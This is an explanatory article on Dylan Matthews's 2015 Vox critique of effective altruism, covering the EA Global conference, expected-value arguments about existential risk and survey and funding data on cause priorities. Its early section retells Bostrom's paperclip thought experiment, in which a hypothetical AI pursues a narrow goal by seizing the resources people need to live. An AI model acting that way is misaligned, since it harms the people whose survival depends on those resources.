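# Dylan Matthews's 2015 Vox critique of effective altruism and the dispute over AI risk and global poverty

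## The conference at Google and what Matthews wrote about it

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Its members use the term "cause area" for a broad problem that a donor or worker might take on, such as global poverty, animal welfare or the dangers of artificial intelligence, and they disagree about which should come first. That disagreement reached a general audience in August 2015, when the journalist Dylan Matthews published *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* in Vox, an American news site. Matthews liked the movement, but he had just attended its main conference, EA Global, and left worried that speculation about AI was drawing effective altruists away from the world's poorest people.

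### Effective altruism in 2015

The movement had two starting points. At Oxford, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill began comparing the cost-effectiveness of charities that fight global poverty, and in 2009 they founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to give away at least a tenth of their income. Around the same time, two American hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell, which researches charities in depth and recommends the few best supported by evidence. Some people in the movement took highly paid jobs to give much of the money away, a practice known as "earning to give".

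The case for poverty work rested largely on cost. Jeff Kaufman, who gave one of the poverty talks at the conference, set out the figures in *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). GiveWell's very rough estimates at the time were about $2,300 to save a life with anti-malarial bednets and about $75 for a year of healthy life through deworming tablets. Britain's National Health Service would pay up to about $50,000 for a healthy year, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would accept costs of up to $9.1 million to avert one death. *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, in The New Atlantis, reports a later GiveWell bednet figure of $5,500, which is still less than a thousandth of the EPA's limit.

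Another strand of the movement worried about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who popularised the concept, published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that outstrip human intelligence. His best-known example is an AI that manages a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. In this deliberately silly story, the AI converts the Earth into paperclips, and then much of the universe. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, explained that Bostrom devised it to expose the habit of picturing such machines as unusually clever people. The serious point, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, is that a capable system with a modest-looking goal could still seek vast physical resources,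 including ones that people need to live.

The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, and Bill Gates recommended it. Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* described Bostrom as having the status of a sage in Silicon Valley. But the Financial Times reported that some AI experts accused Bostrom of alarmism and thought a machine that "thinks" was still several breakthroughs away. A few small organisations were already working on AI risk. Matthews's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe.

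### The weekend in Mountain View

EA Global took place at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California, from July 31 to August 2, 2015. It was the largest of three EA Global events that year; *Effective Altruism Global*, an encyclopedia entry on the series, lists the other two as Oxford and Melbourne. A panel on superintelligence drew the crowd. Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute moderated it, and the panellists were Bostrom, Musk, Nate Soares of MIRI and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook. One of the organisers later wrote that they had scheduled nothing else at the same time because nobody would have come. They opened an overflow room, but people had to stand there too.

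Kaufman's index of the recordings, *EA Global Videos* (2015), gives a fuller picture of the programme. Only one of its thirty or so entries is explicitly about AI, though Bostrom also gave a solo talk, "Astronomical Stakes", and another session covered how to make a difference on existential risk. A session on poverty had three speakers: Kaufman, Eva Vivalt of the research group AidGrade, and Michael Faye of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. Animal advocacy also had three speakers, including Nick Cooney of the Humane League. Roughly a third of the entries were about the movement's own organisations, local chapters and growth. Matthews is also listed, as a speaker on a panel about the media.

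Matthews was a friendly observer. He had written about earning to give for the Washington Post and had profiled the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and now his employer). Ryan Carey, an effective altruist, thought the Vox article was badly wrong about AI, but wrote in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015) that about half of his favourite journalism on the movement was by Matthews. Matthews had not attended one of these conferences before. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the 2026 essay in which he withdrew his dismissal of AI, he recalled that he had still thought of effective altruists as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people". But most of his conversations that weekend were about AI risk.

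### What the article claimed

Matthews began by praising effective altruism. He called its central idea powerful and said it had already saved lives. He credited GiveWell with pushing philanthropy towards evidence and away from personal whim. He also thought effective altruists were "remarkably forward-thinking on factory farming" and took animal suffering seriously without sanctimony. Their farm-animal work gave him hope for the movement's future. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) singled out his approval of the Humane League, which was using the movement's principles to win better treatment for farm animals.

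Matthews framed the article around the complaint that effective altruism had started out mostly fighting global poverty but was "becoming more and more" about funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. His main example was the superintelligence panel, which he called the "most hyped event" of the conference.

He then attacked the reasoning that he thought had led the movement there. When he raised doubts about AI work, people commonly answered that even a minuscule chance of success would outweigh everything done about poverty, because so many future lives were at stake. This is an argument from expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reprinted a passage in which Matthews objected that the same logic could defend almost anything, including paying a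 self-described wizard $10 to save humanity with a spell. Philosophers use the name Pascal's mugging for this puzzle, in which a vanishingly small chance of an enormous payoff seems to oblige a person to pay.

Matthews also questioned the movement's motives. "The computer science majors have convinced each other", he wrote, that the best way to save the world is to do computer science research, though he admitted that he might be overgeneralising. He linked this criticism to demographics, describing the movement as "very white, very male" and dominated by technology workers. He treated this as more than a matter of fairness, arguing that the narrow membership produced "intellectual blinders", which in turn led to the interest in AI. On this account, a more varied movement would have chosen different causes.

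Matthews also worried about meta-charities, which recruit, advise or raise money for other charities instead of helping recipients directly. There is a reasonable case for them, since a dollar spent persuading others to give may bring in several. But Matthews objected that some of the money eventually has to pay for direct help. He wrote that meta-charity, taken too far, produces a movement that is "really good at expanding itself" but not necessarily good at helping anyone.

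Several attendees told Matthews that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with the danger from AI, and this was the remark readers remembered. Matthews explained the arithmetic in a passage that Boing Boing excerpted. About 108 billion people had lived by 2015. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be around 3 quadrillion, and those 108 billion will make up 0.0036 percent of it. If humanity also spreads between the stars and learns to emulate human brains in computers, Bostrom's estimate of future lives rises to 10^52, and the present's share shrinks to almost nothing. The phrase was therefore a claim about proportions, and a person could make it while caring a good deal about malaria. But Matthews had come expecting a movement about malaria, so it is understandable that he took the remark as contempt.

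### The movement's reply

Two staff members of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which organises the conferences, published a response calling the article well worth reading. They answered the charge that effective altruists were self-congratulatory by writing that there was "some truth to this, and we should fix that", but added that people need to notice what has gone well to stay motivated. They were more guarded about diversity, saying that the movement had members around the world, across the political spectrum and from many social backgrounds, but could do better, and that the Centre employed someone full time to improve inclusivity. This did not fully answer Matthews's complaint, which was about race, sex and occupation, because a group with varied nationalities and political views can still consist of white male programmers.

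They rejected the "rounding error" remark outright. They wrote that dismissing the suffering of people in poverty was "not defensible", and that helping people now mattered even to someone who also cared about future generations. They also argued that relief from hunger and disease lets people become better educated and more productive, which raises living standards permanently and reduces conflict, so even a donor who cares mostly about the long run has reason to fund it. This is a good reason to think that poverty work has lasting value, but it does not show that the value is close to that of preventing extinction, which was the comparison the attendees made.

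The staff members also pointed out that Matthews had passed over a featured talk, just before the AI panel, by Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving towards education, development and renewable energy. The talk is fair evidence about the conference but weak evidence about the movement, since the money was Google's. Kaufman, who spoke at the main poverty session, was a late substitute who had misunderstood the invitation and expected to sit on a panel. He discovered about two hours beforehand that he was giving a talk, and skipped lunch to write it. He blamed himself and not the organisers, but the session still contrasted sharply with Musk's appearance, which had an overflow room.

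The reply ended by calling effective altruism "a big tent" with room for people working on present suffering and people worried about the future of mankind. Kaufman made a similar argument a few days later in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015), which imagines an outsider who sees money going to "preventing death-by-evil-robots" instead of bednets and concludes that the movement is wasting it.

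The Centre's staff said nothing about meta-charities, but Matthews's complaint about them probably had more support among effective altruists than any other in his article. Kaufman had told the same conference that "we can't have an entirely meta movement" that keeps growing and then tries to change its purpose, because an organisation optimised for growth would not turn into one optimised for helping. He tried to split his own efforts evenly between growth and helping. On August 25, Peter Wildeford's *EA risks falling into a "meta trap"* (2015) appeared on the movement's forum and drew 65 comments.

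Animal advocates, whose work Matthews had presented as the hopeful part, also left with complaints. That October, a commenter replying to the forum question *Has their been an evaluation of the impact of EA Global yet?* wrote that the organisers had promised vegan catering until the day before and then served some meat, and that the dates clashed with an annual animal rights conference. Some advocates felt snubbed. The commenter had also heard rumours that a few newcomers had left the movement, but could not say how many.

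### How far one weekend can be trusted

In the discussion under Carey's post, one attendee confirmed that people at the conference "definitely used this reasoning" about tiny probabilities, and pointed out that Matthews had attributed it to the people he met, not to MIRI. A second commenter, who had not attended the conference and openly favoured poverty work, said that poverty was being "increasingly marginalised and dismissed" as a cause, and that others had noticed committed poverty donors being treated as incomplete or fledgling effective altruists. The pushback in the thread was mostly about fairness. One comment welcomed the criticism of intolerance but objected to the insinuation about computer scientists, arguing that the same accusation could be made about anybody's favourite cause, including poverty.

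According to *Effective Altruism Global*, Nico Pitney of the Huffington Post, who shared the media panel with Matthews, described these events as gatherings of "nerd altruists", many of them from technology and science. Matthews's article is therefore reliable as a first-hand account. The attitudes he reported existed, and Pitney also noticed what kind of people attended.

Matthews's phrase "more and more" describes a trend, which takes at least two observations to establish, and he had only one, from the place most likely to exaggerate it. The San Francisco Bay Area is the centre of the AI industry, and effective altruists who care about AI tend to move there. A participant in the Oxford conference, which the same team held that month, recalled no such problem, despite caring very little about AI risk at the time. The participant understood second-hand that the Mountain View programme leaned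 moderately towards AI because Musk had accepted, that most people there were keen on the subject anyway, and that those who made the "rounding error" argument were a minority with an outsized presence. The organiser who described the overflow room denied any plan to steer the movement. The team had tried to get Bill Gates, and knew of nobody else in global poverty who was both as famous as Musk and within reach.

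Matthews's surprise may reflect how the movement presented itself rather than a change in its priorities. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, analysed 4,836 documents from the movement and its affiliates, most of them dating from 2006 to 2022. She concluded that existential risk had been central from the start, while the movement presented itself publicly as devoted to poverty. She quotes MacAskill writing in 2012 that newcomers tend to begin with poverty or animals and are often persuaded by the arguments about extinction. If she is right, Matthews encountered a long-standing priority that the movement's public message had obscured. However, her sources are weighted towards leaders and committed members who write online, so they are a poor guide to what ordinary donors believed, as are a weekend's conversations at Google.

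Matthews recalled in 2026 that most effective altruists he knew thought the article was very bad. The 2015 conference was on the record for journalists, and by his account the organisers dropped that rule for every later event because of the article.

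## Can a tiny chance of preventing extinction outweigh help for the poor?

The "rounding error" remark was based on a calculation that Bostrom published in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Matthews quoted the calculation in Vox and explained why he distrusted it. It requires only multiplication, but the numbers are so far outside ordinary experience that several people who worked with them, including Bostrom, made mistakes.

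### Bostrom's multiplication

Bostrom started with his estimate of 10^52 future lives, which allows for space travel and emulated brains. He gave this estimate only a 1 percent chance of being correct, which leaves 10^50 expected lives even if the other 99 percent counts for nothing. He then supposed that somebody reduces existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20. Multiplying 10^50 by 10^-20 gives 10^30 expected lives saved.

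Bostrom's stated answer is far smaller. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a reply to Matthews by Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the movement, reproduces the passage from Vox in which Bostrom values the reduction at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10^11 × 10^9 = 10^20 lives. The 2013 paper has the same wording, so the missing factor of ten billion is Bostrom's mistake, not Matthews's. Matthews then lost another factor of about a billion in his paraphrase, which told readers that the reduction could be expected to save "100 billion more lives" than preventing the genocide of a billion people, or roughly 10^11 lives in total.

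These errors do not change which option wins, since even 10^11 lives is more than twelve times the number of people now alive. But a calculation that favors the same option at 10^30, 10^20 and 10^11 is not much help to a donor, because the enormous population assumed at the start determines the result before anyone considers what the donation does.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes a more modest version from the same paper, which ignores space travel and digital minds. If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, there could be 10^16 future lives of a century each. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save an expected 10^8 lives. Here Bostrom's stated answer, a hundred times the value of a million lives, is correct.

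### Matthews's two objections

In the passage that Ball reprinted, Matthews wrote that a listener might put the chance that his wizard is right at far less than one in a quadrillion. But with 10^52 lives at stake, Matthews put the expected gain from paying the wizard the $10 at 10^32 lives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, devised the original version of Pascal's mugging. As Carey noted in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Yudkowsky offered it as an unresolved puzzle, not as advice. The puzzle is difficult because the mugger can promise any payoff he likes. If the victim objects that the story is a million times too unlikely to be worth $10, the mugger can promise a million times as many lives.

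A person can refuse the wizard and still make decisions by expected value. The wizard offers no evidence, so his listener has as much reason to think the spell will cause the catastrophe as to think it will prevent it, and the two possibilities cancel out. The same argument works against AI charities only if there is also no evidence about their effects.

Matthews also objected that the probabilities in these arguments are "literally just made up". He wrote that giving $1,000 to MIRI might reduce the chance of AI killing everyone by 10^-17, which would save an expected 10^35 lives and make it a brilliant donation. Or it might reduce the chance by only 10^-65, which would save an expected ten-trillionth of a life. He had no faith that anybody understood the risks well enough to tell which figure was right, and he thought the argument depended on being able to tell.

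### What a donation would have to achieve

This objection is easier to judge against the estimated cost of saving lives now. GiveWell (2021), on a page last updated in November 2025, put the average cost of saving a life at from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. GiveWell (2026) reported that it had directed $427 million in a year to programmes that it expected to save 86,000 lives, or just under $5,000 per life.

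If saving a poor person's life costs $5,000, a $1,000 donation saves 0.2 lives on average. Giving $1,000 to AI safety does equally well if the reduction in extinction risk, multiplied by the number of lives at stake, is also 0.2. The result depends heavily on whose lives are counted.

| Lives at stake | Cut in risk needed from $1,000 | Cut in risk needed from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^52 (space travel and digital minds) | 2 × 10^-53 | 2 × 10^-47 |
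| 10^16 (a billion people on Earth for a billion years) | 2 × 10^-17 | 2 × 10^-11 |
| 8 billion (people alive today) | 2.5 × 10^-11 | 2.5 × 10^-5, or 0.0025 percentage points |

On the top row, which the "rounding error" remark relied on, almost any reduction in extinction risk that a person could seriously imagine saves more lives than poverty work, because it only has to exceed 2 × 10^-53. Matthews accepted that row for the sake of argument and so conceded more than he needed to. His "brilliant" donation, which lowers the risk by 10^-17, saves only 0.1 lives if 10^16 are at stake, half of what the same money saves through GiveWell's charities. If only living people count, it saves less than a millionth of a life.

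In the bottom row, the question is whether $1 billion spent on AI safety would have a one in 40,000 chance of preventing extinction. That chance is small, but engineers and insurers work with chances of that size. This row also doesn't depend on how much future people matter. Matthews had said that people who worry about AI must count future people equally with those alive now. Carey replied, citing Yudkowsky, that they need not. If the next dozen generations each mattered only a tenth as much as the present one, together they would still outweigh it. Including them at that discount lowers the cut in risk that AI safety has to deliver to slightly less than half of what it was.

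The comparison is rough because it assumes that ten times the money has ten times the effect and treats all deaths as equally bad, although malaria nets mostly save small children with most of their lives ahead of them. The cost of saving a life will also change. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explained that Coefficient Giving was speeding up its grants partly because it expects saving a life to cost more once more funders support similar programmes. At $10,000 a life, AI safety would need to achieve only half as much, but that difference is small compared with the gaps between the rows.

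### Can an honest estimate be that small?

Alexander attacked Matthews's smaller probability, which he counted as 10^-66, though Matthews's own multiplication implies 10^-65. He thought nobody should ever use such a figure, and he illustrated why with a story. A researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air. A meteorite knocks him onto a roof, and terrorists blow up the building. A newspaper then lands on his face. It reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the 2016 election, and its lottery numbers match the ticket in his pocket, a week after he won the same lottery. Alexander put the combined probability of these events at about 10^-65. Anyone who thinks that $1,000 has a 10^-66 chance of averting an AI catastrophe must therefore consider this story ten times more likely.

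Alexander's example refutes the number, but it also unintentionally shows how unreliable estimates of small probabilities can be. He put the chance of a Trump–Sanders election at one in ten thousand, and within a year Trump was the Republican nominee and Sanders was the runner-up for the Democratic nomination.

Alexander argued more broadly that rough numbers are still useful as a check on intuition. He cited an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the movement, that an average doctor gives patients about four years of healthy life per year of work, while a tenth of the doctor's $150,000 salary, given to the right charity, could provide 300. Even if the figure for doctors were fifty times too low, donating would still do more good. He believed the case for reducing existential risk would similarly hold up despite errors in the estimates. He added that it did not depend on AI,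 because the yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike is known fairly well and is vastly higher than 10^-66.

That holds on the top row of the table but not on the bottom one. When the threshold for $1,000 is 2.5 × 10^-11, a factor of fifty can easily reverse the answer, and Alexander did not argue for any particular figure in that range. He also did not follow the multiplication in his own giving. Less than a third of his donations went to existential risk, and he admitted he could not justify this, calling it "a sanity-preserving exception".

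Carey made a different criticism, that Matthews had given reasons to be uncertain about AI and then treated the uncertainty as a reason to consider probabilities like 10^-50. Carey called this a non sequitur, arguing that a person who does not know whether a claim is true should put its probability nearer to 50 percent than to zero. A commenter on the post defended Matthews by suggesting that a donor should spread belief across the whole range of tiny probabilities. The reply was that a spread of probabilities reduces to a single probability.

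The arithmetic supports that answer. If a donor doesn't know whether the effect is 10^-17 or 10^-65 and gives each a 50% chance, the expected effect is 5 × 10^-18. The smaller number adds almost nothing to this average, so Matthews was wrong to say that the donor must be able to tell the two apart.

However, the average depends heavily on the top of the range. Suppose one donor gives a 1 percent chance to an effect of 10^-8 and otherwise expects none. The average is 10^-10, four times what the bottom row requires. A second donor, who is just as sceptical but whose best case is 10^-10, gets an average of 10^-12, which is 25 times too small, and should give to GiveWell. No experiment available in 2015 could have shown which donor was right. The same commenter also said the research might speed up the catastrophe. If that is likely enough, the average becomes negative, and a larger future population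 makes the donation look worse. Matthews exaggerated the precision the argument needs, but he was right that somebody has to supply a number and that there was little to base one on.

### A likely danger and an uncertain remedy

MIRI thought Matthews had misunderstood which probability was small. *AI and Effective Altruism*, which MIRI published a few weeks after his article, says that existential risk from misaligned AI is "high-probability if we do nothing to avert it". MIRI said its staff would have moved to other research if they had thought the danger very unlikely. They did not want donations made "just in case", and they quoted Yudkowsky's 2013 statement: "I abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning".

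Part of the confusion came from Bostrom's remark on the superintelligence panel that people had a "low" probability of making a difference on AI risk. Matthews and others took this as an admission that the danger was speculative. When MIRI asked, Bostrom explained that he had meant the chance that any one member of the audience would save the world, not the chance of a catastrophe. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

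Carey used the same comparison, quoting Rob Wiblin, another speaker at the conference. Wiblin put the chance that one volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and remarked that nobody dismisses campaigning as a trick of decision theory. Yudkowsky argued more generally that when a large project either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar can only slightly raise its chance of success. In his view, the reasoning becomes Pascalian only when the whole project has a tiny chance of success and its supporters use the size of the potential benefit to end the discussion.

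This is a good answer to the charge that small probabilities are disreputable in themselves, but it is less helpful for estimating how small the probability is. Campaign volunteers can look up past margins and turnout, whereas AI safety had no past successes to count. Applying even the bottom of Wiblin's range to each $1,000 gift would imply the very strong claim that $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. The bottom row of the table requires only one four-thousandth of that effect, so the case for AI safety can hold at much lower odds than Wiblin's, but it still needs some evidence that the work has any effect.

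Carey also answered four doubts about AI that Matthews had raised in a single paragraph. Matthews was unsure that human-level AI was possible. Carey replied that the median AI researcher gave even odds of it arriving by some date between 2035 and 2050. Matthews doubted that intelligence alone would let a computer dominate people. Carey replied that intelligence gave humans dominion over animals, and that software already traded shares and flew drones. Matthews suggested that AI might remain a tool with no aims of its own. Carey replied that a powerful enough tool would let one person rule everyone else. That danger is serious but not obviously one of extinction, so it does not fit the calculation Matthews was attacking. Finally, Matthews questioned how anyone could define "friendliness" in a machine. Carey said only that MIRI had worked on the question before and would probably return to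 it, which more or less concedes that it was open.

One commenter accepted that superhuman AI would probably be bad for humanity but wanted evidence that human-level AI would lead to something far more powerful, and that anybody had a credible chance of changing the outcome. The person who replied called the second question "harder". They listed some theoretical results, millions of dollars from wealthy donors, a popular book, dozens of supportive experts and meetings with the British and German governments, but granted that none of this yet showed the path to friendly AI. Matthews's defender in the thread concluded that, if the guesses about effectiveness were wrong, all current donations "could end up doing basically nothing". This problem remains even if catastrophe is very likely, because a particular donation may still do nothing to prevent it.

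MIRI's disavowal also did not account for the people Matthews had quoted. Alexander wrote that the AI risk movement did not use the Pascalian argument very often, but Matthews had heard it repeatedly at the conference. Carey and MIRI showed that a better argument was available, but not that people at the conference in Mountain View were making it. In his 2026 retraction, Matthews praised Alexander's reply as the most persuasive statement of the case against him, but he did not return to the question of tiny probabilities.

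### What philosophers have made of tiny probabilities

Philosophers now use "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of a good, however small, can beat a certain but modest good if the uncertain good is large enough. Hayden Wilkinson defended it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. People who reject fanaticism must either rank very similar gambles inconsistently or let a tiny difference in probability outweigh any difference in value. Their choices can also depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

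Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) describes a series of trades that starts with a guaranteed good. Each trade looks sensible because it makes the prize enormously larger and only very slightly less likely. After enough trades, however, the person has exchanged a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. The only options are to accept that gamble, to refuse one of the sensible-looking trades, or to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

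Matthews's wizard is therefore a problem for expected value, but every rival theory has implausible implications of its own. The obvious fix is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, but Yudkowsky's point about large projects counts against it. A $1 billion programme's chance of preventing extinction could be well above the cut-off, while the chance that any one $1,000 share makes the difference is below it. Every donor would then have a reason to withhold money from a programme they all think is worth funding.

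Thorstad instead questions the number of lives. He argues that estimates like Bostrom's overstate the value of reducing risk, partly because they leave out later dangers. At a billion people per century, humanity must survive ten million centuries to reach 10^16 lives, and making this century safer only gets it to the next one. If every century brings a 1 percent risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last about 100 more centuries, which makes 10^11 lives. The cut in risk required of a $1,000 donation then rises from 2 × 10^-17 to 2 × 10^-12, about one-twelfth of the cut required when only living people are counted. Astronomical totals require humanity to survive the present dangers and then remain almost perfectly safe for an extremely long time.

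In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and MacAskill estimated the value of AI safety spending without relying on minute probabilities. They assumed, meaning to be cautious, that the risk of existential catastrophe from AI was 0.1 percent. They also assumed that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert 1 percent of that risk, lowering the total risk by 0.001 percentage points. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the money would save an expected 80,000 lives, compared with 200,000 through GiveWell's charities. AI safety would match those charities if 20 billion lives were at stake, two and a half times the present population.

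## Whether AI displaced poverty, and whether self-interest explains it

Matthews also claimed that effective altruism had started with global poverty and was turning to AI, and that computer scientists had talked one another into funding computer science. These claims are about the movement itself, so we can test them against more than a decade of surveys, grant databases and old forum posts without settling the argument over tiny probabilities.

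### What members put first

The EA Survey has asked people in the movement about their priorities since 2015. Respondents rate each cause on a scale from "no resources" to "top priority", and they may give more than one cause the top rating. Participation is voluntary, so the results describe people engaged enough with the movement to complete a long survey about it.

Global poverty was the clear leader in 2015 and still the most popular single cause four years later, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*. But when respondents had to pick one broad area, 41 percent chose the long-term future and the prevention of catastrophes, more than chose poverty. Of the 1,944 people who said whether they had changed their main cause since joining, 42 percent had. Among the 784 who said which cause they had left, 57 percent named global poverty and 11 percent climate change. If those 784 are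 typical of everyone who switched, about a quarter of all respondents had joined with poverty as their main cause and later switched to another.

There was much less movement in the other direction. Of the people who picked poverty when forced to choose, 84 percent had never changed cause, whereas most of those who picked the long-term future had. This is the best support for Matthews's phrase "more and more", because it shows individuals changing their minds, while an average can shift because different people answer. The switchers had been in the movement for 3.6 years on average, so many must have switched after his article appeared.

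By 2024, when about 1,850 people rated the causes, AI risk and global health were level at the top. About 35 percent called AI risk a top priority, 30 percent said the same of global health, and about 70 percent put each at or near the top. Global poverty no longer led, but most of its support remained. When asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave an average of 37 percent to causes that help people in the near term and 35 percent to longtermist causes, which aim to protect the long-run future.

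The averages combine highly engaged members, who favor longtermist causes, with less engaged members, who favor near-term human causes such as poverty. Jamie Elsey and David Moss's *EA Survey* (2024), which reports about 3,000 responses from late 2022, found that 47 percent of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, while 13 percent gave it only to near-term human causes. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26 and 31 percent. In the later 2024 survey, highly engaged respondents would give 39 percent of resources to longtermist causes and 30 percent to near-term human ones, while less engaged respondents would give 30 and 46 percent. People who travel to California for a weekend conference on charity are likely to be highly engaged, so Matthews probably met the part of the movement most interested in AI.

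One explanation is that people come to prioritize AI as they learn more about it. Another is that those who still prioritize poverty lose interest in a movement focused on other causes. Gleiberman reports that many who resisted the emphasis on AI seem to have drifted away since 2018. People who leave don't usually answer the next survey, and the number of responses fell by more than a third between 2022 and 2024. The survey doesn't follow the same people from year to year, so it can't show how much of the change came from persuasion rather than departures.

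### Where the money went

Matthews had noticed effective altruists talking more about AI risk, but very little money had gone to it when he wrote. In August 2015 GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Musk had also given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to pass on to researchers. Coefficient Giving made its first longtermist grant that year and named AI safety a priority only in 2016.

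The large grants for AI safety came after Matthews's critique. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its funding for technical AI safety (research on making the systems themselves safe) rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is nearly 80 times the combined 2015 budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, although this compares one funder's grants with two recipients' budgets. It is less than a sixth of the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025.

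That fraction understates AI's share, because technical research is only part of the work. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the 2024 total at $168 million when security and the training of new researchers are included, nearly four times the narrower figure. Coefficient Giving's publicly listed grants for 2025 suggest a total of roughly $400 million for AI safety in the broadest sense. Whether AI looks like a minor item or a dominant one therefore depends on which figure is used.

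Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommended charities in 2026, which GiveWell expected to be a little over a tenth of the funder's giving that year. This is close to the $157 million for technical AI safety, but neither figure covers its whole field, since Coefficient Giving also makes its own global health grants. It has since committed the $3.5 billion that Reid announced for GiveWell's recommendations in 2027 and 2028, an average of ten times the 2026 amount per year.

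Funding for global poverty grew over the decade to 2022 even as its share of effective altruist money fell. Tyler Maule's *Historical EA funding data* (2022) added up $2.6 billion in public grants since 2012 and found that about 63 percent had gone to global health. Global health's share fell from nearly all of the money in 2012 to a projected 54 percent in 2022, but total funding grew faster than that share shrank. GiveWell's fundraising rose from $293 million in 2020 to $595 million in 2021.

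GiveWell's fundraising did fall once, by more than 40 percent, from over $600 million in 2022 to $355 million in 2023. GiveWell had warned that its largest donor, Coefficient Giving, would give less, and Coefficient Giving provided $100 million of the 2023 total, according to *GiveWell fundraising up 17% in 2024*. *Metrics Report 2025* shows fundraising back up to a record $616 million. Coefficient Giving renewed its support partly because its main funder had more assets and wanted to spend them faster, and partly because it had revised its estimate of how cost-effective GiveWell's recommendations were. These reasons suggest that the earlier drop was not caused by a shift of money to AI.

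These figures can easily mislead. Jacco Rubens's 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data* first concluded that longtermist priorities were squeezing global health, but Rubens withdrew some of his conclusions after readers pointed out missing grants. In the corrected data, GiveWell held steady while the movement's total funding grew. One reader calculated that between 2022 and 2024, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had eliminated a major donor, global health grants fell by 9 percent and longtermist grants by 13 percent. Another objected that these tallies count only funders that identify with the movement, and that most of the money behind evidence-based poverty charities may come from elsewhere. If so, the share that goes to poverty depends largely on which funders the compiler counts as effective altruists.

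Spending also seems to have lagged behind opinion. Elsey and Moss describe a smaller survey from the winter of 2023–24, in which about 600 respondents would have given 30 percent of resources to global health and 23 percent to AI risk. The global health share was lower than the movement's estimated spending in 2019, but higher than leaders polled that year thought ideal.

### Was AI there from the start?

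The surveys and grants support the second half of Matthews's story, that the movement turned towards AI. The documents give less support to the first half, that it began with poverty. Gleiberman found that Ord was already writing with Bostrom in 2004 and was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when he conceived Giving What We Can, whose first logo Bostrom helped to create. Ord credits Jason Matheny with introducing him to the health statistics that let him compare charities. In 2006 Matheny was arguing that reducing existential risk was the most cost-effective way for donors to save lives. Beckstead, who later co-wrote the paper on the paradox about tiny probabilities, helped to found the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010 while working on existential risk. His 2013 dissertation was called *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*.

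Karnofsky and Hassenfeld built GiveWell's reputation on recommending only proven programmes, and they began to explore riskier ones in 2011, four years after they started. Matthews's account is therefore fairly accurate about GiveWell but inaccurate about the Oxford founders. Many donors came to the movement through GiveWell's recommendations, and for them AI was a later addition.

Some critics think the founders hid their real aims. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, makes this charge in the Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, which draws on Gleiberman's work and collects old forum posts. In 2011 a high-school student remarked on a forum that the careers project that became 80,000 Hours only ever seemed to talk about "lives saved". An influential member of Giving What We Can replied that this was exactly right for the project's public face, and that the project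 should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", short for existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only insofar as it eventually brought people into "the actual plot". Alexander wrote in 2015 that even people who, like him, supported AI charities agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Jan Kulveit, who had attended a 2016 conference in Oxford, later compared the gap between the public material and what core members believed to "a conspiracy or a church", though he said he was exaggerating.

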